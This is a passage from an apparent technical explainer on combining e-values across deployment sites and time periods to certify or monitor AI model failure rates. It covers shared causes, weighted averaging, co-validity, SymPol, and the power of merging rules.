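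The factors failed because the early interactions revealed what kind of month it was. After a few hundred clean interactions, the chance of failure on the next one is well below 1%, so the expected factor is above 1. In the method for automated model searches, Guo explicitly assumes that the null holds given the joint history of all environments, and warns that for correlated data it is not enough for the null to hold on average.

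E-values may be multiplied if each has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, given the relevant history. If the evaluator fixes the stakes in advance and uses only the final product, that history is just the earlier e-values. If the evaluator also reads full logs or incident reports when setting stakes or deciding whether to stop, the history must include those as well.

### How a shared cause breaks the product

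The same problem arises between sites. Let Z be a condition that all K sites share, such as whether a new jailbreak is circulating, and let m(Z) be the expected e-value at a site given that condition. For simplicity, m is the same function at every site. Each e-value is valid on its own if m(Z) averages at most 1 over the possible conditions. Take the case where it averages exactly 1, and suppose that the sites are independent once Z is known. Then

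$$\mathbb{E}[E_1E_2\cdots E_K] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[m(Z)^K\big] \;\ge\; \big(\mathbb{E}[m(Z)]\big)^K \;=\; 1 .$$

The inequality holds by Jensen's inequality, since the average of the Kth powers of m(Z) is at least the Kth power of its average. For two or more sites, equality holds only if m(Z) does not vary. With two sites, the expected product is 1 plus the variance of m(Z), and the excess over 1 grows quickly with more sites.

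Suppose, for example, that every site's e-value is 1.1 in a quiet month, which has probability 0.9, and 0.1 in a month with a jailbreak. Each e-value is valid, because 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. An e-value of 1.1 is also unremarkable, since a site gets about that from 12 clean interactions. But with 32 sites, the product in a quiet month is 1.1 to the power 32, or about 21.1. It therefore exceeds 20 with probability 0.9, whereas a valid e-value would do so with probability at most 0.05. The product's expected value is about 19.

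If quiet and bad months occurred independently at each site, the individual e-values would look exactly the same. But all 32 sites would be quiet together only 3.4% of the time, and the product would stay within the 5% limit. The evaluator cannot tell from one site's log which of these two situations applies.

Neither hedging nor a weaker shared cause solves the problem. With hedging at λ = 1/2, each quiet site contributes a factor of 1.05, and the score passes 20 at 62 sites. With a weaker shared cause, where the e-values are 1.01 and 0.91 instead of 1.1 and 0.1, the product still exceeds 20 with probability 0.9 once there are 302 sites. Large deployments can exceed these counts because the factors can also be single interactions, of which there are millions.

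The same mistake is less worrying in an alarm test. Suppose each site's alarm score is 0.9 in quiet months and 1.9 in the one month in ten when a jailbreak is circulating. These scores also average 1, and with five sites the product reaches about 25 in every bad month. The false alarm rate is then 10% instead of 5%, but every false alarm coincides with a real attack that someone would probably want to investigate. In a certification test, the errors all fall in quiet months, when nobody has a reason to investigate.

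Dependence in the other direction is harmless. Suppose an attacker can target only one of two hospitals each month and picks it at random. The attacked hospital scores 0.1 and the other scores 1.9. Each e-value again averages 1, but the product is always 0.19. More generally, Ramdas and Wang state that the product stays valid if low scores are no more likely to occur together than under independence.

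### Harmless and harmful sharing

Sites that run the same AI system always share something, Z. The evaluator can still multiply their e-values if the sites are independent given Z and each e-value would remain valid for someone who knew Z. This validity condition means that each e-value's expected value is at most 1 for every possible value of Z. When both conditions hold, the expected product is also at most 1. Ming and colleagues prove that such e-values are co-valid, a condition between independence and sequential validity.

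Shared model weights are the clearest harmless case. A flaw in the weights appears at every site, but the null is about this particular model. If the model is unsafe at a site, that site's e-value has an expected value of at most 1 even conditional on the weights. Only the interactions that come up remain random, and these can be independent across sites. Sharing weights does matter if the claim is about the developer's training process, because a thousand sites running one model then provide only a single draw from that process.

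When sites share a source of questions, whether their scores may be multiplied depends on how each site's questions are chosen. Suppose four hospitals each test the assistant on the same 100 questions and find no failures. Each score is 2.24 and the product is 25. But if the assistant gives the same answers everywhere, the last three hospitals add no evidence, and the combined score should still be 2.24. Suppose instead that each hospital draws its own 100 questions at random, with replacement, from a large common bank, and the null is that the assistant fails on at least 1% of the bank. Knowing the whole bank doesn't help anyone predict the next draw, so the evaluator may multiply. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses*, prove a similar result for fixed benchmarks, in which each stream presents its questions in its own random order. Their guarantee is about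 the benchmark itself, and they point out that a claim about future tasks needs a further assumption about how those tasks arise.

Outages, like the attackers in the jailbreak example, are a harmful shared cause. Suppose an assistant fails only when its servers are down, which is 1% of the time. Over a year it fails in about 1% of interactions, but between outages no hospital records a failure, and a busy network could collect 373 interactions without a failure in an afternoon.

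Sharing one grader across sites can cause two problems. A grader who regularly misses failures makes every site's score too high, so no score is valid even on its own. A grader who is strict in some months and lenient in others may leave each score valid on average but move all of them up or down together. Using a separate grader at each site would remove the second problem, but the first would remain if all the graders missed the same kinds of failure.

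Medical researchers have pooled evidence from trials run under strongly shared conditions. *ALL-IN meta-analysis* (2021) describes two such projects from the Covid-19 pandemic, one with seven trials and the other with four, that tested whether the tuberculosis vaccine BCG also protects against Covid-19. According to *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis* (2026), the pooled analysis could reach a conclusion before any trial had finished. It relied on two trials that happened to capture a winter wave of infections in South Africa and a surge in the Netherlands after the summer.

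A wave of infections that reaches several trials at once is a shared cause, but it does not bias the comparison within a randomized trial. If the vaccine has no effect, a wave changes how many people fall ill, but not whether they are more likely to come from the vaccine group or the placebo group. An evaluator of AI systems can get similar protection by randomly assigning interactions to a new assistant or an old one, so that anything that affects both equally cancels out. However, this only supports a claim about which assistant is better, not a claim that either of them fails in fewer than 1% of interactions.

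### Counting each cluster once

When the evaluator can't rule out a shared cause, it is safer to treat all the data that cause may affect as a single piece of evidence. Guo tested this by simulating clustered observations under a true null, with 20,000 runs at each of several levels of correlation within clusters. At a correlation of 0.95, treating every row as separate evidence produced false threshold crossings in 72.8% of runs, compared with 1.27% when Guo combined each cluster into one bounded unit of evidence.

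A correlation of 0.95 is extreme, since the rows in a cluster are then nearly identical. Most real logs are probably much less correlated, but a weak shared cause can do the same damage if there are enough rows, as in the case of 302 sites.

In the running example, the evaluator could treat each month as a cluster and replace the product of that month's factors with their average. An average of e-values is valid no matter how the interactions within the month depend on one another. The null then only requires that, given the earlier months, the expected failure rate in the next month is at least 1%.

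Evidence now accumulates very slowly. A month of clean interactions multiplies the score by 1.0081, whether it contains one interaction or a million, so reaching 20 takes 373 clean months, or about 31 years. Even with q = 0 it takes 299 months. A better formula would not help much, because an assistant that works perfectly in 99 months out of 100 and fails every time in the other one also has a long-run failure rate of 1%. Ruling out such an assistant takes hundreds of months of observation.

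Evaluators therefore need either a further assumption or a narrower claim. If they have good reason to believe that shared causes last less than an hour and that different hours are independent, they can treat each hour as a cluster and collect 373 clean hours in about 16 days. Otherwise, they can limit the claim to the current month's conditions. The null is then that the assistant fails in at least 1% of interactions under those conditions. If interactions are independent given the conditions, 373 clean interactions from any mix of sites are enough to reject it, but the result no longer applies once a new jailbreak starts to circulate.

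## What can be combined when the dependence is unknown or only partly known?

If several sites might share an outage or a grader, an evaluator should not multiply the sites' e-values but can always average them. If the evaluator knows nothing about the dependence, no rule other than averaging is worth using. Better rules are available if the evaluator knows a little more, for instance that each site's e-value would stay valid for someone who had seen all the others.

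### Weighted averages

Suppose K sites produce the e-values E₁, …, E_K. Before seeing them, the evaluator fixes nonnegative weights w₁, …, w_K that add up to 1. If every site's null is true, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_kE_k\Big] \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\mathbb{E}[E_k] \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \;=\; 1 .$$

The proof uses only the fact that the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, which is true under any dependence. In betting terms, the evaluator divides one unit of money among K tickets and adds up the payouts. If the tickets tend to win together, the total payout varies more, but its expected value stays the same. In the shared-cause example from the previous section, 32 sites each score 1.1 in a quiet month, so their product is 21 but their average is 1.1. The four hospitals that each score 2.24 on the same 100 questions have an average of 2.24,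 which is exactly the evidence they have together.

The weights may be unequal. An evaluator who expects hospital A to grade most of the interactions might plan weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three hospitals. With scores of 400, 50 and 0.1, the weighted average is about 255, compared with a plain average of 150. The evaluator may also hold some money back, which is the same as including a constant e-value of 1 in the average.

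The weights cannot be chosen after seeing the scores, because putting all the weight on the highest-scoring site gives the maximum, whose expected value can be as large as K. For example, if one site picked at random scores K and the others score 0, every e-value is valid but the maximum is always K. Dividing the maximum by K makes it valid again and is equivalent to the standard alarm method for several streams described earlier. The equal-weight average is never smaller than the maximum divided by K, so it rejects whenever that method does and sometimes when that method does not.

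Averaging is also useful within a single site. The scores for q = 0.2% and q = 0.6% come from the same log, so multiplying them would count every interaction twice. Their average is valid and is never less than half the higher score. If there are no failures, the average reaches 20 at the 439th interaction, compared with the 373rd for q = 0.2% alone and the 743rd for q = 0.6% alone. An evaluator who doesn't know which stake will suit the system can therefore average the two scores.

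The disadvantage is that an average can never exceed its largest input. Ten hospitals with a score of 5 each have an average of 5, and so would a thousand. (The next section looks at how much this slows detection.)

### Why no other rule works under every dependence

Wang (2025), in *The only admissible way of merging arbitrary e-values*, proved that this disadvantage is unavoidable. Consider a merging rule F that returns an e-value for any e-values E₁, …, E_K, however they depend on one another. For every such rule there are fixed nonnegative weights, adding up to at most 1, with which

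$$F(e_1,\dots,e_K) \;\le\; 1+\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,(e_k-1) \qquad\text{for all scores } e_1,\dots,e_K .$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the scores and the constant 1, which gets the remaining weight. A rule is admissible if no other valid rule always returns at least as much and sometimes more. The theorem means that the admissible rules are exactly these weighted averages. Vovk and Wang had already proved this for rules that treat all sites alike, where the only choice left is the constant's weight.

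To see why no valid rule can return more than the larger of 1 and the largest input, suppose a rule turned scores of 5 and 5 into 25, as multiplication does. Suppose also that one shared event with probability 1/5 gives two hospitals a score of 5 each, and that both score 0 otherwise. Each score has an expected value of 1, so both are valid. But the rule returns 25 one time in five, so its expected value is at least 5. If the scores were independent, as in the previous section, both would be 5 only one time in 25. With the shared event, a valid rule can return at most 5 for these inputs. The same construction works for any scores whose maximum M is above 1, with all sites receiving those scores together with probability 1/M and 0 otherwise. If no score is above 1, the scores could be constants, so a valid rule can't return more than 1.

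Ruling out the maximum itself requires another example. Suppose the two hospitals' e-values are (2, 0) or (0, 2) with equal probability. Both e-values are valid, so the rule's outputs for these two cases must average at most 1. A rule that returns 2 for (2, 0) must then return 0 for (0, 2), so it puts all its weight on the first hospital.

*A simple geometric proof for the characterisation of e-merging functions* (Clerico, 2025) extends this argument into a short proof of the theorem. If a finite set of possible outcomes has probabilities that make every site's score average exactly 1, the rule's outputs must average at most 1. The outputs form a surface above the space of possible scores, and this constraint means that the lowest concave roof over the surface has height at most 1 at the point where every score is 1. Because the roof is concave, some plane has height 1 at that point and lies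 on or above the roof everywhere. This plane is the weighted average in the theorem. Its weights cannot be negative or add up to more than 1, because the plane would then fall below zero somewhere, and the rule never returns a negative number. Unlike Wang's proof, Clerico's does not assume that the output never decreases when a score increases.

Wang's original proof uses optimal transport, which studies how to match up given distributions in the best or worst possible way. Here the distribution of each site's score is given, and the problem is to find the dependence between sites that maximizes the rule's expected output. A duality theorem converts this into the problem of finding functions φ₁, …, φ_K, one for each site, whose sum φ₁(e₁) + … + φ_K(e_K) is never below the rule's output. The smallest expected value that such a sum can have equals the worst case over all dependences, and the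 expected value of the sum depends only on each site's own distribution. Wang then shows that, up to an arbitrarily small error, one set of functions works for all distributions of e-values, and that each function lies below a straight line. These lines add up to the weighted average.

The theorem also implies that no test that is valid under every kind of dependence can do better than a weighted average. Suppose a test uses all the site scores and wrongly rejects a true global null at most 5% of the time, whatever the dependence. A rule that returns 20 when the test rejects and 0 otherwise is then a valid merging rule. By the theorem, some fixed weighted average is at least 20 whenever the test rejects, so an evaluator who rejects when that average reaches 20 will reject in all the same cases.

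### Averaging within periods and multiplying across them

Deployments usually run for many weeks, and the evaluator may know more about the dependence between weeks than about the dependence between sites. Let E_{k,t} be the factor by which site k's score changes in period t. The evaluator can average the factors within each period and multiply the averages:

$$M_T \;=\; \prod_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{k,t}\,E_{k,t}\Big).$$

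Taking a weighted average of the sites' factors in each period and multiplying the averages across periods is valid if each factor has an expected value of at most 1 given the records of all sites up to the end of the previous period. The weighted average then has the same property, whatever the dependence between sites during the period. The product of the averages is therefore an e-process with respect to those joint records, and the evaluator may stop after any period. The weights may change between periods if they are set before each period starts, so in an alarm test the evaluator can move weight towards sites where failures have been appearing.

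The alternative is to multiply the factors within each site and then average the sites' running scores. The two methods can give quite different results. The table shows three examples with two sites, two periods and equal weights.

| Factors at site A | Factors at site B | Average within periods, then multiply | Average the running scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 2 | 1.56 | 1 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.13 |
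| 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |

In the first row, each period's average is 1.25, and 1.25 squared is about 1.56. Both running scores end at 2 × 0.5 = 1, so their average is 1.

The results differ because averaging within periods pools all the winnings and divides them equally again before the next period, while averaging running scores leaves each site's winnings where they are. Redistribution helps when the evidence moves between sites, as when different sites fail in different months. Leaving the money in place works better when the same site keeps producing the evidence, as in the second row. An evaluator who doesn't know which pattern to expect can put half the money into each method, since the average of the two results is valid whenever both are.

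The two methods also need different conditions. Averaging the running scores at a date fixed in advance only requires each site's score to be valid by itself. Stopping at a time that depends on other sites' results requires more, as a later section explains. Averaging within periods requires each site's next factor to be fair even to someone who has read every other site's log up to that point.

This stronger condition fails if problems spread from site to site. Suppose each hospital's monthly factor is 2 with probability 1/3 and 0.5 with probability 2/3, so its expected value is 1. Hospital B's February factor always equals hospital A's January factor, perhaps because a jailbreak takes a month to spread, and the other factors are independent. Each hospital's two-month score is still valid, and so is the average of the two scores. But averaging within months and then multiplying gives an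 expected value of 1.125, because A's January result predicts B's February result. The excess over 1 could grow with more sites and more months. Longer periods can help, since a jailbreak that spreads within a quarter would then mostly be a shared cause within one period, and averaging is still valid under that kind of dependence.

Neither method corrects for dependence within a site. If a shared cause makes each hospital's score invalid, averaging the scores does not help.

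### Co-valid e-values

Between complete ignorance and independence, there is an intermediate condition that many sets of sites may meet. E-values are co-valid if each has an expected value of at most 1 under the null, given all the others:

$$\mathbb{E}[E_k \mid E_j \text{ for all } j\ne k] \;\le\; 1 \qquad\text{for every } k .$$

Independent e-values are always co-valid, and co-valid e-values are always sequentially valid, since sequential validity requires only that each e-value be fair given the earlier ones. Neither implication holds in reverse. E-values from sites that share only the model's weights are co-valid but not independent if the null is about that model, as in the previous section. If a hospital sets its stake after reading another hospital's log, the two e-values can still be sequentially valid, but they may not be co-valid, because the second may reveal how well the first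 hospital did.

Co-validity allows the evaluator to use a whole family of merged scores at once. Let A_j be the average of the products over all groups of j sites:

$$A_j \;=\; \binom{K}{j}^{-1}\sum_{|S|=j}\;\prod_{k\in S}E_k , \qquad A_0=1 .$$

A₁ is the plain average and A_K is the product of all the scores. For scores of 10, 10 and 0.1, the average is 6.7 and the product is 10. The products of the three pairs are 100, 1 and 1, which average 34. Only this pairwise average is above 20, because one of its terms multiplies the two strong scores without the weak one.

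Vovk and Wang had shown that each A_j is an e-value if the inputs are independent, but the evaluator had to choose j before seeing the scores. Ming and colleagues proved that for co-valid e-values the evaluator may look at all the sizes and take the largest result:

$$P\Big(\max_{0\le j\le K} A_j \ge x\Big) \;\le\; \frac1x \qquad\text{for every } x>0 .$$

One divided by this maximum is therefore a p-value. In the example it is 1/34, or about 0.029, so the evaluator can reject the global null at the 5% level, which neither the average nor the product would have allowed. The method is called SymPol because the sums in A_j are elementary symmetric polynomials. For the three hospitals with scores of 400, 50 and 0.1, the maximum is about 6,680, but this is again evidence only against the global null.

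The calculation is fast even for fifty sites, which have about 10¹⁵ possible groups, because the groups don't have to be listed. For e-values of 10, 10 and 0.1, multiplying out (1 + 10z)(1 + 10z)(1 + 0.1z) gives 1 + 20.1z + 102z² + 10z³. The coefficients are the sums of the products for groups of each size, and dividing them by the number of groups (1, 3, 3 and 1) gives the averages.

### An old conjecture about hedging

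The result also settles a conjecture about the hedged product from the previous section when it uses the same fraction λ for every e-value. In 2003, Wang and Zhao conjectured that if the e-values are independent and have the same distribution, the evaluator can pick the best λ in hindsight and still reject at 1/α with an error of at most α. They proved this only for one or two e-values. In 2005, Gaffke extended the conjecture to all independent e-values.

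Ming and colleagues' proof of the conjecture follows from one line of algebra once they have the bound on the maximum. Multiplying out the hedged product gives

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K}(1-\lambda+\lambda E_k) \;=\; \sum_{j=0}^{K}\binom{K}{j}\lambda^j(1-\lambda)^{K-j}A_j .$$

The coefficients are the probabilities of a binomial distribution, so they add up to 1. The hedged product is therefore a weighted average of the A_j and cannot exceed the largest of them, whatever λ is. For scores of 10, 10 and 0.1, the best λ in hindsight is about 0.70, which gives a hedged product of 19.7, just below the threshold of 20, while the largest A_j is 34.

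To prove the bound on the maximum, Ming and colleagues treat the group size j as if it were time. The sequence A₀, A₁, …, A_K is not a series of fair bets, because it can be expected to rise after a high value. For example, two independent e-values might each be 0 or 2 with equal probability. If both are 2, then A₁ is 2 and A₂ must be 4. If only one is 2, then A₁ is 1 and A₂ is 0. But the chance of ever reaching a threshold depends only on how the sequence behaves while it is still below that threshold, where the steps do not raise it on average. Ming and colleagues prove a version of Ville's inequality for sequences with this property, which are called demi-supermartingales. Each step adds one more e-value to a group of others, so the proof requires co-validity to ensure that the added e-value is fair given all the rest.

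If the sites are fully independent, a test proposed by Gaffke is even stronger. It adds a zero to the list of scores and gives the K + 1 numbers random weights, drawn uniformly from all sets of weights that add up to 1. The p-value is the probability that the weighted average is at most 1. Vlassis and Thomas proved in 2026 that this is valid for independent e-values. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible*, show that Gaffke's p-value is never larger than the one from SymPol. For scores of 10, 10 and 0.1, it is about 1/39 instead of 1/34. If all the scores are at least 1, both p-values equal one divided by the product of the scores. Gaffke's rule can itself be improved. For two scores of 10 and 0.1, it gives a p-value of 0.182, and the same paper constructs a valid rule that gives 0.175. Nobody has proved that Gaffke's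 p-value is valid under co-validity, so SymPol is the safer choice for sites that share something.

Both methods also work on a single log, with individual interactions as the e-values. Choosing λ in hindsight then means choosing the stake q in hindsight. If the evaluator fixes the number of interactions in advance and sees no failures, 299 interactions are enough to reject at the 5% level, as in the fixed-sample test in the first section. With one failure, SymPol needs about 570 interactions. Gaffke's method needs 473, because it coincides with the classical exact test for data of this kind. These numbers all assume that the interactions are independent.

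### Why the largest result is not an e-value

For a single test, a result of 34 from SymPol means the same as an e-value of 34, but the evaluator cannot validly multiply it by further evidence. In the example with two e-values that are each 0 or 2, the maximum of A₀, A₁ and A₂ is 4 with probability 1/4 and 1 otherwise, so its expected value is 1.75. Suppose an evaluator repeats this test every month on new data and multiplies the maxima. The product can never fall, because A₀ is always 1. It quadruples in a quarter of months on average and passes 20 after three such months, which takes a year on average, even though the null is true.

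An evaluator who wants to continue collecting evidence has to choose in advance how to combine the A_j. For scores of 10, 10 and 0.1, the plain average of A₁, A₂ and A₃ is 16.9, which is an e-value that the evaluator can multiply by next month's. The evaluator could instead convert the p-value back into an e-value. One standard formula, 1/(2√p), turns 1/34 into 2.9, which is less than the 6.7 from averaging the three scores. Testing every size and converting the result afterwards can therefore lose most of the evidence.

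The guarantee also holds only for a fixed set of inputs, so the evaluator can't run the test, get a result of 15, add another site and run it again. For bounded data, Ming and colleagues mention a correction for the hindsight version of the hedged product that permits stopping at any time. It multiplies the threshold by 2√(n + 1) for n observations, so with 99 observations the threshold rises from 20 to 400.

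SymPol needs more than sequential validity, as Ming and colleagues show with a counterexample using two e-values. The first is 2 or 0 with equal probability. If the first is 2, the second is always 1. If the first is 0, the second is 8 with probability 1/8 and 0 otherwise. Each has expected value 1 given what came before, so the product is valid. But the outcome (2, 1) has a product of 2, and (0, 8) has an average of 4, so an evaluator who may choose between product and average after seeing both e-values gets at least 2 in either case. These two outcomes have a total probability of 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16, while a valid e-value reaches 2 with probability at most 1/2.

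In this counterexample, the second site stops betting if the first has won and makes a long-odds bet if the first has lost. Real sites might do something similar without bad intent, for example if a coordinator tells a hospital to use a bolder stake because results elsewhere have been disappointing. Each site may still adapt its stake to its own log, since that creates no dependence between sites. If sites adapt to one another, the evaluator should go back to the ordinary or hedged product, with the fractions set in advance.

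### Exchangeable e-values

E-values are exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. They may still depend strongly on one another. Running the same randomized analysis several times on the same data can produce exchangeable e-values, for example by testing on different random subsamples of one log.

For exchangeable e-values, the evaluator can update a running average after each one and reject if it ever reaches 20. An inequality in *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) guarantees that the error stays within 5%. E-values of 40, 0.1 and 0.1 have a final average of only 13.4, but in that order the evaluator rejects because the running average starts at 40. If the 40 comes last, the running average never reaches 20. Because the order can change the result, the evaluator can't choose it after seeing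 the e-values.

Scores from different hospitals are rarely exchangeable, because the hospitals differ in size and patients, but the evaluator can make the scores exchangeable by shuffling them at random. If the scores are 40, 0.1 and 0.1, two of the three possible positions for the 40 lead to a rejection. This does not contradict Wang's theorem, because the decision now depends on chance as well as the scores. But a safety decision that depends on a shuffle may be hard to defend, and anyone who shuffles again after an unwelcome result loses the guarantee.

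### Scores that tend to offset one another

The product can stay valid when scores tend to offset one another, as with the attacker in the previous section who could target only one of two hospitals. *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (Chi, Ramdas and Wang, 2022) lists sampling without replacement as another example. Suppose four hospitals each draw 100 questions from a common bank of 10,000, and no question goes to more than one hospital. The null is that the assistant fails on at least 1% of the bank. If one hospital draws many difficult questions, fewer are left for the others.

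If the stakes are fixed in advance, the expected product of the four scores is at most the product of their expected values. Four clean tests with a score of 2.24 each therefore give a valid e-value of 25. The number of questions must also be fixed in advance, because once several failures have turned up, the failure rate among the remaining questions may be below 1%. The next bet may then favor the evaluator, who can exploit this by choosing when to stop.

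A weaker condition, and one that is simpler to state, is that no two e-values are positively correlated. The expected product of any pair is then at most 1, so, as Wang points out, the evaluator may use pairwise products and their averages. An evaluator who had planned to average over pairs would get 34 from e-values of 10, 10 and 0.1, and unlike the SymPol maximum, this average is itself an e-value. But the condition does not justify multiplying three or more e-values. Suppose the e-values from three sites are (2, 2, 2), (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) or (0, 0, 2), each with probability 1/4. Any two of them are independent, so the pairwise products are valid, but the product of all three is 8 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 2.

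An evaluator can still use the product of e-values from two positively dependent sites if they know how strong the dependence can be. Wang notes that if the expected product of two e-values under the null is at most some known bound, dividing their product by that bound gives a valid e-value. If two hospitals each have an e-value of 5 and the bound is 1.25, the evaluator can report 25/1.25 = 20, compared with 5 from averaging. The bound has to come from outside the test, because a single pair of e-values doesn't show how often the two sites' e-values are high together.

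## How much power does each merging rule give up?

Merging rules with the same 5% error level can need very different amounts of data. Suppose 50 sites run the certification test with q = 0.2%, and the evaluator tests the global null that all 50 have unsafe systems. The table shows how many interactions each clean site needs under four rules, compared with 373 for a site tested alone. Bonferroni, the standard method for several streams, here requires the highest score to reach 1,000. The mixture is half the average plus half the product. The product and mixture figures assume that the sites are independent.

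| Rule | One clean site, the other 49 scores near zero | All 50 sites clean |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 859 | 859 |
| Average | 859 | 373 |
| Product | never | 8 |
| Mixture | 945 | 10 |

With one clean site, averaging divides its score by 50, so that score has to reach 1,000. With 50 clean sites, all the scores are equal, so the average equals each one. The product then needs 400 graded interactions across the fleet, while the average needs 18,650.

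### What averaging and multiplying cost

Because the average of K scores is at least the highest score divided by K,

$$\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}E_k\Big) \;\ge\; \log\big(\max_k E_k\big) \;-\; \log K .$$

Averaging over K sites loses at most log K compared with knowing the best site in advance. For 50 sites that is 486 clean interactions, and each doubling of the number of sites adds about 86. The loss does not grow with time, so it matters less as the best site's score rises. With unequal weights, a site with weight w loses at most log(1/w), which is about 63 clean interactions for a weight of 0.6 and 286 for a weight of 0.1.

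The product has no such limit on its losses, because its logarithm is the sum of all the log scores, including the negative ones. With q = 0.2%, a site that never fails gains 0.0080 in log score per interaction. A site that fails in 1% of interactions loses 0.0081 on average, which cancels the gain from one site that never fails. A site that fails in 2% cancels the gains from three such sites.

This is a serious weakness in an alarm test, where the evaluator often wants to find one faulty site among many healthy ones. In the alarm test with q = 3%, a site that fails in 3% of interactions gains an average of 0.0132 in log score per interaction, while a healthy site that fails in 0.5% loses 0.0148, so one healthy site outweighs one faulty site on average. In a fleet of 50, the product tends to rise only if at least 27 sites are faulty. But if all 50 are faulty, it typically raises the alarm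 after about five interactions per site.

The mixture is always at least half the average and at least half the product, so its logarithm is at most log 2 below that of the larger one. That is why it needs only 86 more interactions than the better rule in the first column of the table (945 instead of 859) and 2 more in the second (10 instead of 8).

### Four alarm rules compared

Bharti and colleagues compared the same four rules for alarm tests on k streams of data. Each observation is a number between −1 and 1, such as a model's predicted probability minus the true label, and the null hypothesis for a stream is that their true average is zero. Each observation Z multiplies the stream's score by 1 + λZ, where λ is the stake. An algorithm called Online Newton Step adjusts λ after every observation and keeps it between −1/2 and 1/2. If a single stream's true average is Δ, the expected time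 to an alarm is at most on the order of (1/Δ²) log(1/(αΔ²)), so a fault half as large takes roughly four times as long to detect.

For several streams, the paper proves upper bounds on the expected time to an alarm. For faults of a fixed size, the table gives the terms that the paper treats as dominant when k is large and α is small.

| Rule | One faulty stream (sparse) | All k streams faulty (dense) |
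|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | log(1/α) + log k | log(1/α) + log k |
| Average | log(1/α) + log k | log(1/α) |
| Product | log(1/α) + k log k | (1/k) log(1/α) |
| Mixture | log(1/α) + log k | (1/k) log(1/α) |

The k log k term arises because the algorithm has to learn how to bet. It places small bets even on streams with no fault, and these tend to lose. The proof allows for a loss of up to 2 log(4t) in each stream's log score after t observations, and taking the product adds these losses across all k streams.

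The dense column makes the product look somewhat better than it is. If every stream is off by ε, the full bound also contains the term (1/ε²) log(1/ε²), which does not shrink as k grows. Having k times as many faulty streams therefore makes the bound k times smaller only when α is small enough that this term hardly matters. These are also upper bounds, so a large one does not prove that a rule is slow. The simulations are better evidence of how fast each rule is.

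The main simulation had 250 streams and 1,000 runs, with α = 1% and therefore a threshold of 100. Faulty streams had an average of 0.1 in absolute value, and all streams had the same variance. The outcome depended on how many streams were faulty:

- **Few faulty streams.** Bonferroni and the average were fastest, and the mixture was almost as fast. The product had not raised an alarm after 1,000 observations per stream. (The paper gives the faulty share as 5% in its description of the setup and as 1% in its results, so either about twelve streams were faulty or only two or three.)
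- **30% faulty.** All four rules took about equally long, with scores crossing the threshold after roughly 140 to 200 observations per stream. The product first fell almost to zero, then rose steeply.
- **75% faulty.** The product crossed the threshold within 50 observations per stream, the mixture nearly matched it, and the other two took longer.

The researchers also tested ConceptCLIP, a model that classifies medical images, on ten groups of images such as brain scans, chest X-rays and mammograms. The model's average error was at least 0.05 in either direction in eight of the ten groups, and the product and mixture rules detected this fastest. The researchers then corrected the predictions for every group except colon endoscopy, where the average error was about −0.09. The Bonferroni and average rules were now fastest, with the mixture close behind. The product was slower but still raised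 the alarm, probably because nine healthy streams lower it far less than 200 or more do.

The mixture therefore seems the best default for someone who doesn't know how widespread a fault will be, but it is valid only when the product is. The paper's setup includes an assumption that observations are independent within each stream, but none about independence between streams. Its proof for the product nevertheless splits the expected value into one factor per stream, which requires independence between streams or something close to it. The null in these tests is also very strict. Hardly any real classifier has an average error of exactly zero in every group, so with enough data the alarm would go off for almost any model. An operator would probably want a null that allows small errors.

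### Choosing which site to sample next

The comparisons so far assume that every site supplies data at the same rate. If graders are scarce, the evaluator may want to choose which site supplies the next graded interaction. This choice does not affect validity under the global null, because if every site's null is true, the next factor has an expected value of at most 1, given the record so far, whichever site the evaluator picks. Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan (2026) prove this in *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* for a score that multiplies the factors in the order they arrive.

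The evaluator must choose both the site and the stake before learning anything about the interactions to be graded. For example, a manager who hears that one hospital had a quiet morning must not send a grader to score that morning's log.

The choice of site can greatly affect power. Suppose one of 50 sites never fails and the others fail in exactly 1% of interactions. An evaluator who visits the sites in rotation has to grade about 18,650 interactions to collect 373 from the perfect site, even if they know to bet only there. An evaluator who knew which site to visit would need only those 373.

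Sandoval and colleagues propose SPRUCE, a method for finding the best site while collecting data. For each site, it calculates how fast the score would have grown with the fixed stake that turned out best. It then adds an allowance for uncertainty, which shrinks as the site supplies more data and slowly grows while the site isn't sampled. SPRUCE takes the next observation from the site with the highest total.

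Let g be the highest expected growth in log score per observation that any site and any stake can offer. The paper proves that, within a broad class of betting methods, the expected number of observations before rejection is at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{g} .$$

For a site that never fails, g is −log 0.99, or 0.01005, so the bound for α = 5% is about 298 interactions. SPRUCE approaches the bound as α becomes very small, without needing the best site or stake to be specified in advance. In Sandoval and colleagues' simulations, its growth rate eventually matched that of a method given the best site from the start, while the growth rates of rotation and random selection were close to zero. With 50 sites and an α of 5%, exploring could still add considerably to the number of interactions needed. The theory also assumes that each site's data keep the same distribution over time, which may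 not hold for a deployed AI system.

Averaging also works with adaptive sampling. In *Peeking with PEAK*, Cho, Gan and Kallus (2024) average the evidence across streams in a test that stays valid even if the tester doesn't know the rule that selects the streams. When the aim was to identify the best of several options, the test used up to 85% fewer samples than existing stopping rules.

Where to send graders depends on the claim being tested. In an alarm test, sampling where the score grows fastest means grading more interactions at the sites that seem to be failing, which most operators would want. In a certification test, the same rule sends graders to the safest site and shows only that at least one site is safe. To show that every site is safe, the evaluator should send graders to the site with the lowest score, because the minimum score cannot rise until that site's score does.

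### The price of being able to stop at any time

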